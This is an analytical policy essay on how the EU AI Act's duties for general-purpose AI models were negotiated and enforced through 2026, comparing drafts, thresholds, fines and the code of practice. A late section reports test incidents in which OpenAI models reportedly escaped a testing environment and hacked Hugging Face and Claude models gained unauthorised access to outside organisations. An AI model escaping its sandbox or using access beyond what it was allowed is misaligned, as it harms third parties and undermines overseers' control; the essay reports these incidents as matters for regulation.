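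Industry was also campaigning. On 27 November, the day Agence Europe quoted Amnesty International's appeal, six technology and industry groups wrote to the negotiators. They asked for co-regulation, in which companies and public authorities develop rules together, and objected to new requirements on copyrighted training data. Industry also had far more access to the Commission. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. If outside pressure had decided the matter, the negotiators should have dropped the duties on models first.

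Some later work nevertheless treats the December deal as a success for the lobbyists. In *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, Wang (2025) asks why the EU weakened rules that it had defended against the large technology companies until June 2023. After tracing the decisions in order and comparing rival explanations, Wang concludes that European start-ups such as Mistral succeeded where Google and Microsoft had failed because they had privileged access to their own governments, seemed more credible as sources of information, and shared the EU's wish for technological sovereignty.

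Wang compares the deal with Parliament's text of June 2023. The rules were weakened after that text, and some of the start-ups' lobbying came early enough to have contributed, since Mistral opened its Brussels office in the summer and the two tiers emerged in October. The joint paper came later and cannot have caused the move to two tiers. Wang also writes that the deal merely encouraged self-regulation for most general-purpose models, but this is wrong, because Breton described transparency requirements for all of them.

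## What the December agreement kept and what it conceded

The final Act's model rules require far less of most developers than Parliament's text of June 2023 did, but much more than France, Germany and Italy had proposed. They are stricter than the Spanish presidency's draft of 28 November for some models and lighter for others.

The table compares the four texts. Parliament's text is the set of amendments that the European Parliament (2024) published in the EU's Official Journal. The joint paper is by Italy, France and Germany. The November draft comes from the presidency's note to the ambassadors, which the Council of the EU circulated. The final rules are in Articles 51 to 56 of the Act, with fines in Article 101. The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 53*, part of an online edition that marks amendments, shows no changes to the basic duties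 as of 27 July 2026.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Joint paper, 18 November | Presidency draft, 28 November | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of foundation models | Developers of foundation models | Providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models | Providers of GPAI models |
| Duties on all models | Risk mitigation, data governance, performance and safety, energy, documentation, quality management, registration; three more for generative AI | A model card | Model evaluation, documentation, information for downstream firms, copyright policy, training-content summary, marking of AI-made output | Documentation, information for downstream firms, copyright policy, training-content summary |
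| Extra duties on the top tier | No top tier | No top tier; the governments opposed one | Risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity, work with the Commission on codes | Model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity |
| How to identify the top tier | Not applicable | Not applicable | High-impact capabilities (presumed above 10²⁶ FLOP), wide reach (presumed from 10,000 business users in the EU), or a decision by the AI Office | High-impact capabilities (presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP), or a decision by the Commission |
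| Role of codes | None for these duties; technical standards instead | Codes of conduct in place of statutory duties | A way to show compliance | A way to show compliance until a technical standard exists |
| Sanctions | The Act's general penalties | None at first | Fines of up to "[X]%" of worldwide turnover, after a delay of "[one year]" | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
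| Enforcer | National authorities | A governance body that "could" check model cards | The Commission, through the AI Office | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Open source | No exemption | Not mentioned | No exemption in the articles, but a question to governments about adding one | Exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk |

The new term, GPAI model, covers much the same models as "foundation model" did, and GPT-4 would meet either definition. Parliament's definition was partly about how a model is made. Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog, quotes its requirement that the model be "trained on broad data at scale". The final definition is about what the model can do, and Gstrein and colleagues quote its requirements of "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks.

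### What every provider owes

Article 53 contains four main duties, which apply to every provider of a GPAI model unless the open-source exemption covers it:

- **Technical documentation.** The provider describes the model's training and testing and the results of its evaluation. The AI Office and national authorities can ask to see this.
- **Information for downstream firms.** Companies that build on the model must receive enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act.
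- **A copyright policy.** The provider must have a way to identify and respect the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of having their works mined for data.
- **A training-content summary.** The provider publishes a "sufficiently detailed" summary of what it trained the model on, using a template from the AI Office.

Providers must also cooperate with the authorities. Those based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024).

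The duty to inform downstream firms addresses one of the main criticisms of the joint paper. A firm that thinks its provider has broken the rules can complain to the European Commission, which explains the procedure in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The provider can still protect its trade secrets, so there will probably be disputes about how much it has to reveal.

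All four duties concern disclosure or copyright. None requires the provider of an ordinary model to make it safer, and this was Parliament's largest concession. For models below the upper tier, the chapter on GPAI models in the final text drops Article 28b's requirements on risk reduction, data governance, safety and quality management. The duty to design models with energy use in mind became a duty to report energy consumption, which Kutterer lists among the details the documentation must cover.

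On training data, however, the final Act goes further than Parliament did. Parliament wanted only providers of generative models to publish a summary, and only of their copyrighted training data. The final Act requires every provider to summarize its training content in general. It also requires the copyright policy, which Article 28b did not mention.

Open-source models get a partial exemption. It applies if anyone may use, modify and share the model, and the developer publishes its parameters, or weights, along with information on its architecture and use. The developer then does not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for downstream firms, but still needs the copyright policy and the training-content summary. The exemption makes some sense, because a company that can download a model can test it directly. But the weights do not show how the developer selected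 the data or which tests the model failed, so a firm building on an open model may have less information than one that buys access to a closed model.

The final exemption is narrower than the one the presidency floated on 28 November, which would have covered all of the Act's requirements.

### What the most powerful models owe in addition

Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties. They must evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, because a thief who copies the weights can use the model without its owner's safeguards.

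These are the only provisions for models that directly require a developer to reduce danger. They resemble parts of Article 28b, which also called for risk mitigation, evaluation and cybersecurity. Parliament therefore kept much of the substance of its safety rules, but for far fewer models.

The duty to mitigate risk became slightly broader at the end of the talks. In the November draft, it covered risks from placing a model on the market, putting it into service or using it. The final Article 55 also covers risks from developing the model. It is uncertain how much this adds, because the Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

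"Systemic risk" has a narrower meaning in the Act than "large risk". Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models and have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The November definition omitted fundamental rights and instead mentioned "products, capital and services".

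Kutterer finds these definitions circular. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and systemic risks are the risks specific to such capabilities. Neither definition specifies which capabilities are dangerous. Kutterer cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4's risks, which included biased output, disinformation and help with weapons. Developers had already found most of these risks in smaller models. If "specific" means new to the most advanced models, a provider could argue that many well-known harms fall outside its duty. The explanatory paragraphs of the December text suggest a broader reading, since they mention discriminatory content and effects on democratic processes.

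### How a model enters the upper tier

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two routes into the upper tier. A model belongs there if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also place a model there by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

Training compute is roughly the working speed of the computers multiplied by the time they run. Suppose a company uses 10,000 chips, each of which completes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Together they complete 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 29 days and 10²⁶ after about 289 days. The main attraction of such a threshold is that a developer can work this out before training starts, whereas nobody can say in advance how well a model will do on a test of its capabilities.

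The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act* shows that, under the final text, the two weeks can also start when it becomes known that the model will meet the condition. A company with a large training run under way may therefore have to notify the Commission before the model is finished. The November draft counted only from when the model met the requirements.

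A provider whose model passes the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold can still argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the provider must make the case. Kutterer compares this with the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, which lets a company contest its designation. Kutterer expects the vague definitions to encourage such challenges.

For a model below the threshold, the Commission bases its decision on the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission also mentions the number of users, scalability and the tools the model can access. Kutterer expects the compute threshold to "decay over time". Developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of less computing, so a model well under 10²⁵ FLOP may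 later match one that was well over it. The criteria give the Commission a way to deal with this weakness.

The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a follow-up rule that the main law empowers it to adopt and that Parliament or the Council can veto. Parliament and the governments had disagreed on six points over whether to use delegated or implementing acts. Parliament won delegated acts for the threshold, while the governments kept implementing acts for the procedure on fines.

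### What changed in the last ten days

The November draft set the threshold for the compute presumption at 10²⁶ FLOP. By 7 December it had fallen to 10²⁵, according to the leaked compromise text that Kutterer analysed. The lower threshold covers more models, so on this point the rules became stricter after the ambassadors had discussed the draft.

The change mattered immediately because, by outside estimates, GPT-4 had taken somewhat more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but probably no model available in December 2023 had reached 10²⁶. On compute alone, the November threshold would have left the upper tier empty until the next generation of models arrived.

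Even so, 10²⁵ FLOP was close to the lenient end of the thresholds the negotiators debated, which Kutterer reports ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁶. At 10²¹, the upper tier would have included many models that small companies could afford to train. A prominent research paper of July 2023 had suggested 10²⁶ as one simple way to identify models that might be dangerous, and Kutterer finds it unclear how 10²⁵ relates to danger. The chosen threshold looks more like a compromise that would cover the leading models of the day than a scientific estimate.

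The December agreement weakened the test based on business users. In the November draft, a model also belonged in the upper tier if its reach gave it a significant impact on the EU market, and the draft presumed this once 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. A model with many customers would have qualified without any unusual capabilities. The December text lists the same figure only among the criteria the Commission may consider when deciding whether to designate a model.

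This change probably helped popular suppliers of smaller models, including any European start-up that hoped to sell widely to businesses. It also fits Google's complaint that the number of users is a poor guide to danger. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which wanted to use the number of business users to identify dominant providers, got less than it had asked for. The issue was still under study in 2025, when the Commission's research service published *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, on how much a model's reach should count.

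The November draft would have required every provider to evaluate its model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The final Act requires this only of providers in the upper tier. Other providers must still document how they tested the model and what they found, but the Act doesn't prescribe how thorough the tests should be. This is a real saving for small developers, because good evaluations require time, computing power and skilled staff.

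The final Act also moved the duty to mark AI-generated output from model providers to providers of AI systems, under Article 50. The draft would have required model providers to make synthetic text, images, audio and video detectable by machine. The move changed little for companies such as OpenAI, which supply both the model and the system. But a developer that only supplies a model to others does not have this duty, which fits the three governments' view that the law should regulate systems rather than models.

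### One model under the four texts

To see the differences, suppose a company trains a language model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take the 10,000 chips above about 87 days. It keeps the weights private and has 2,000 registered business users in the EU.

- **Under Parliament's text,** the company would owe all seven duties in Article 28b and the three extra duties for generative AI. The amount of compute would make no difference.
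- **Under the joint paper,** it would have to publish a model card covering matters such as the model's size, uses, limits and security testing. If the card was misleading, the company would face no sanction at first.
- **Under the November draft,** the model would be in the lower tier, because it is below both 10²⁶ FLOP and 10,000 business users. The company would have to evaluate and document the model, inform downstream firms, adopt a copyright policy, publish the training-content summary and mark the output. It would not have to assess systemic risks, report incidents or meet the cybersecurity duty.
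- **Under the final Act,** the model would be presumptively in the upper tier. The company would have to notify the Commission and meet the four basic duties and the four additional ones.

The lower threshold added three safety duties for this company in ten days. The final Act is closer to Parliament's text than to the joint paper, but it leaves out Parliament's requirements on data governance and quality management.

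The result depends on the model's size and number of users. The next table assumes that the authorities make no special decision about the model and that the provider does not contest its classification.

| Training compute | Business users in the EU | Tier in the November draft | Tier in the final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,000 | Lower | Upper |
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 12,000 | Upper | Upper |
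| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 12,000 | Upper | Lower |
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,000 | Lower | Lower |

Changes made in the last ten days tightened the rules for large models with few customers and loosened them for smaller models with many. Providers of small models that stayed in the lower tier throughout also had fewer duties, since they no longer had to carry out a state-of-the-art evaluation or mark the model's output. If they released the model as open source, only two of the four main duties still applied, the copyright policy and the training-content summary.

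The company with the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP model would have the full set of duties even if it released the model openly, because the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

### The fines

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine model providers that break the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission can also fine a provider for withholding documents, supplying misleading information, refusing access to a model for an evaluation, or ignoring a measure it has requested. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

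Some news reports gave a higher maximum fine. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (July 2025), an article about model providers, cited fines of up to 7% of global turnover. That is the ceiling for prohibited uses of AI, such as social scoring. The legal journal eucrim's *Parliament and Council Reach Provisional Agreement on World's First AI Rules* had listed the ceilings separately, with €35 million or 7% for prohibited uses and €15 million or 3% for breaches of other duties. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the ceilings would be €700 million and €300 million.

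The fixed amount matters more for small companies. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and below that the €15 million ceiling applies. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to 15% of it, five times the rate for a large company. Article 101 sets no lower ceiling for small firms, which is odd after so much argument about sparing European start-ups. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, though, so it would be unlikely to go near the maximum for a minor breach.

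The three governments partly got the initial period without sanctions that they wanted. The duties applied from 2 August 2025 and the fines only from 2 August 2026, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance guide. The November draft would probably have meant a longer wait, since it delayed fines until one year after the Commission published the necessary implementing acts. The Commission adopted its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July 2026. On that timing, the draft would have delayed fines until at least July 2027.

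The delay in the final Act also ended on a fixed date, whereas under the joint paper sanctions might never have followed.

The 2026 regulation also allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before it has formally opened proceedings, in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage. For a company that depends on selling access to its latest model, this could cost far more than a fine of 3% of turnover.

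### What the three governments gained and lost

Codes are the clearest thing the governments gained. A provider can rely on a code of practice to show that it complies with its duties, and the Commission must take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine. The companies that would have followed the governments' codes of conduct can therefore do something similar under the Act. (The code that experts drew up in 2025 is a separate matter from the bare legal provision agreed in 2023.)

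But the codes lost some of their legal weight in the final days. In the November draft, following an approved code gave a provider a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities would start by assuming it complied. In the final Act, only European harmonised standards give that presumption, and providers can rely on codes until such a standard exists. The governments had some reason to be content with this, since their joint paper had also recommended European standards. They had less reason to like the change for providers outside a code. The draft had expressly allowed these providers to use "self- or co-regulatory instruments" to comply, but the final Act dropped these words and requires "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

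The governments also got lighter duties for most models. Below the threshold, the final Act resembles a legally enforceable version of their model card, with copyright rules added. The governments had said they most wanted to protect the developers of these smaller models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* later eased the burden on companies that adapt existing models by explaining that not every modification or fine-tuning creates a new model. Under Parliament's text, a company that specialised someone else's foundation model for generative AI would have owed the three extra duties itself.

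Providers could still use model cards, but the cards lost their central role. A footnote in the November draft called for an explanatory paragraph about them. Article 53 specifies what the documentation must contain but not its format, so a provider can use a model card if it covers everything on the official list. That list is longer than the governments' examples. The November version included the number of parameters and the model's intended tasks, but also the origin of the training data, the main design choices and the computing power used.

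The joint paper's proposals might have given the public more information than the final Act does. The governments wanted developers to make model cards "available". They did not specify to whom, but the cards that companies already issued were usually public. They also said the authority should publish suspected violations. Under the final Act, providers give technical documentation to the authorities on request and a shorter version to downstream firms. Article 53 requires them to publish only a summary of the training content, which does not have to discuss the model's limits or the results of its safety tests.

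Despite these gains, the governments lost on each of the points that had made their paper controversial. The Act has two tiers, statutory duties for every provider of a GPAI model, and fines that apply from a fixed date. The governments had also wanted the law to concentrate on GPAI systems. The November draft still had a separate article for those systems, which set requirements for any that could be used directly for a high-risk purpose. In the final Act, the chapter on general-purpose AI covers only models.

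## Whether the surviving rules bind or amount to self-regulation

France, Germany and Italy lost on tiers, statutory duties and fines, but the pessimists may still have been right about the substance. Although the surviving duties are law, they could amount to self-regulation if they require very little or if companies in practice judge their own compliance. There is now some evidence on this, because providers have had to follow the model rules since August 2025 and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

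### The case that little survived

In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory gave one of the harshest verdicts, calling the deal "a major victory" for the developers of the most advanced AI systems. It said negotiators had deleted most of Parliament's binding obligations, such as checks on fundamental rights, and that "only a set of transparency rules" remained. The group acknowledged that models trained with more than a certain amount of compute would face stricter duties, but said GPT-4 was the only system that met the threshold at the time.

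This is nearly right for ordinary models, whose providers have few duties beyond disclosure, but wrong for the upper tier, whose providers must also mitigate systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

The remark about GPT-4 could apply only to the time it was made, because a fixed threshold covers more models as developers use more computing power. By the summer of 2026, most of the upper-tier providers the Commission was dealing with had signed its code of practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). The group was still small, as one of the open letters of November 2023 had intended.

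The start-ups' reactions seem to support the harsh verdict. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes Mistral's Arthur Mensch, who told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha called the current version "fine" and credited "significant improvements on the finish line". Months earlier, Mistral's Cédric O had warned that the Act could kill the company. Either the negotiators had softened the rules a good deal, or O had exaggerated the threat.

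Andrulis's remark suggests that the rules were softened, and small developers were spared some duties in the last ten days of talks, which partly supports this. But if GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold, neither start-up had a model in the upper tier, so their approval concerned only the lighter duties and is poor evidence of what the Act requires of OpenAI.

A company can also find a rule "manageable" and still be bound by it. Mensch continued to object to some of the rules, and said that the Act should not force him to disclose business secrets. He would have had little reason to argue about disclosure if Mistral could have ignored those duties.

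### A company that refuses to sign

The joint paper and the final Act both rely on codes, but in the Act a code only helps a provider show that it meets duties set by law. A company that signs a code and keeps its promises might behave in much the same way under either arrangement. The arrangements differ when a company refuses to sign, because the Act's duties still apply to it.

Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. It complained that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", but it still had to comply with the Act, as Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported.

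If Meta then releases a model in Europe trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act requires it to notify the Commission, adopt a copyright policy, evaluate the model and mitigate its systemic risks, just as a signatory must. Meta would have none of these duties if they came only from a voluntary code. It may choose its own methods, but it has to satisfy the Commission that they are adequate. Article 55, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies this requirement to the upper tier as well.

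Companies that refuse to sign the code have a harder time proving compliance. The European Commission expects them to report what they have done and explain how it satisfies the law, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares their measures with the code. Officials can therefore still use the code to judge a company that has rejected it. These companies may also face more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about their practices.

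The table compares the two kinds of code. The middle column is based on the weaker reading of the joint paper, in which the obligation comes from the code, not the Act.

| What the provider does | If the code replaces the duty | If the code shows that the provider meets the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Never signs | It has no duty | It keeps every duty and has to prove compliance another way |
| Signs only one chapter | It owes only what that chapter contains | It keeps the other duties and has to prove compliance with them another way |
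| Signs and later withdraws | Its obligations end | It keeps every duty but loses the easier proof |
| Signs and breaks a commitment | It faces no sanction at first | The Commission can investigate whether it has also broken the law, and fine it if so |

Two of these cases answer the Future of Life Institute's objection that X had simply left the EU's disinformation code. A company can also withdraw from the AI code at any time, but its statutory duties stay the same. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok used on X, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules.

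In its questions and answers on the code, the European Commission states that the code "does not impose obligations", by which it means that the Act already imposes them. Quoted alone, the phrase could suggest that the model rules are voluntary.

A better argument for the pessimists is that many of the duties are vague. The Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity, for example, without specifying which attackers a company should be able to resist. Whoever writes the code decides much of what such words mean in practice, so companies that controlled the drafting could have made a binding duty require almost nothing.

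### The code of July 2025 and its signatories

Companies took part in the drafting but did not control it. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, who held three rounds of consultation with more than 1,400 participants, including companies, academics, campaigners, rights holders and governments. The experts received over 1,600 written submissions. This process was closer to what Parliament's negotiators had asked for in November 2023 than to the joint paper, which relied on best practices among developers.

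The experts published the code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are relevant to every provider, and its chapter on safety and security only to the upper tier. The Commission and the AI Board then confirmed that the code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

Mistral and Aleph Alpha both signed the code, although both had opposed model rules in 2023. In *A Signature and a Stance*, Aleph Alpha wrote that the AI Office had invited it to help with the drafting, and that progress comes from engaging with rules rather than resisting them. It also praised the code for requiring transparency towards downstream firms, which critics had accused the joint paper of neglecting. A company has an obvious reason to present its signature as a matter of principle, but this position is still very different from opposing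 model rules.

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Newswav had reported about 26 in August 2025. The Commission gives no reason for the difference, which could reflect withdrawals or corrections to the list. Meta and the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, were not on the list. The law applies whether or not a company signs, which is especially important for these developers.

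The signatures are ambiguous evidence of how much the code requires. Many large companies signed, possibly because it mostly describes what they already do. But Meta refused, and it would have had little reason to do so if the code imposed no burden on it.

### A year of duties without fines

During the first year, the lack of fines made the arrangement resemble what the three governments had proposed. The AI Office also promised not to reproach signatories that were slow to implement the whole code, and to treat them as acting in good faith.

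Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have even more time to comply, until 2 August 2027. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is one of them. Corporate Europe Observatory had singled it out as the only model above the threshold, yet it would be among the last to come under the rules if OpenAI kept it on the European market.

The AI Office used the year to collect information and hold "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about their handling of systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler describes the office's approach at the time as very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so this is a first-hand impression, but only from the providers' side.

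Cooperation did not produce full compliance, even with one of the simpler duties. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that several major companies appeared slow to meet the requirements and that their disclosures were vague. This is some evidence for the pessimists, because it suggests that a legal duty without a penalty may achieve little more than a voluntary code. However, the year without fines had a fixed end, and companies knew that the Commission could fine them afterwards.

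### What the Commission has done with its powers

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information and access to models, order a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled. The change was largely that the Commission could now compel providers to cooperate. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying in June that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory".

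The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and that providers in the upper tier received additional questions about their safety duties. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

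The governance body in the joint paper probably could not have made 30 companies on three continents answer questions about their safety work. Under the Act, a company can be fined just for refusing to answer.

Two incidents that summer became the first real test of the rules. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September Regnier told journalists that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

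In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. The Commission had not opened formal proceedings, though some headlines that month already called the request an investigation.

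The Commission had still not done so by 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and reports that it was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. In these two cases the Commission had therefore used only the mildest of its new powers.

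Four months is a short time for a regulator to go from first questions to a fine, so the absence of fines is weak evidence that the rules do not bind. The officials may also expect long cases. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that under draft rules from October, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years.

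### Models that misbehave in testing

The two incidents also exposed doubt about what the rules cover, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews asked in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the Act applies to models that escape a testing environment, and Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

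The Act covers systemic risks from developing a model, but not models that a company uses only for research before release. Whether the Act applies may therefore depend on whether the models involved were already on the EU market at the time of the tests.

If the lawyers who doubt the Act's reach are right, the upper tier has a serious gap in scope, because a dangerous model can do damage before anyone sells it. The gap would not make the duties voluntary for models on the market. But supporters of the rules would take little comfort in that if the law did not also bind OpenAI when one of its unreleased models hacks another company from the laboratory.

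### Whether anyone can check the companies' answers

The most persuasive argument that the Act amounts to self-regulation concerns verification. A provider in the upper tier tests its own model, assesses the risks and tells the AI Office what it found. In November 2026 several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' self-declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify these, including how much compute a company had used and how its models had performed in evaluations.

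The AI Office has the legal power to do much of this, since it can demand access to a model and evaluate it, but it may not have enough staff. It had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). If all 72 people in those two teams worked on the companies that received the August requests, there would be just over two people per company. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget.

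Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the campaign group Pour Demain, which signed the November letter, that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which also favours strict enforcement, suggested a more modest response to the same staff shortage, telling Soares that the office should focus on the few providers with the most capable models. This seems workable, because the duties that most need checking apply only to those providers.

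Enforcement also depends on political will. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of a very big price. Most of the companies that could face large fines under the AI Act are also American. If the Commission feared retaliation, it could choose not to use its powers, and the upper tier would then depend largely on the companies' good faith.

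### The amendments of 2026 and the three governments

The EU reopened the AI Act before the Commission had used any of these powers. On 16 June 2026 Parliament approved a simplification law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Commission could begin to fine model providers, so it would have been a convenient opportunity to weaken the model rules.

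The law mainly delayed the rules for high-risk uses. The European Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products. It mentions no reduction in model providers' duties, and *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the amendments neither suspended nor postponed those duties.

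The amendments gave the AI Office a larger role. It now generally supervises a system as well as the general-purpose model it is built on when one company, or two companies in the same group, develop both, as with ChatGPT. In such cases the office can also carry out on-site inspections.

By August 2026, the rules in force were almost the reverse of what France, Germany and Italy had wanted. A company that sells recruitment software has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements, but the developer of the language model in that software already has statutory duties and can be fined for breaking them.

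It is less clear what the three governments thought of the model rules by then. France asked the Commission in February 2024 to reconsider the threshold for systemic risk, but the threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in July 2026. The three governments also obtained no cut in the model duties when the Council negotiated the omnibus. Evidently neither they nor anyone else could remove the duties, but this does not show that the three governments had come to like them.

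The governments that disliked the model rules also had a much weaker bargaining position by 2026. In 2023 they could threaten to block a deal, because a failure to agree would have left the EU without any rules for models. In 2026 a failure to agree on the omnibus would have left the model duties unchanged and denied businesses the delay to the high-risk rules. To repeal the duties, those governments would have needed new majorities in both the Council and Parliament.
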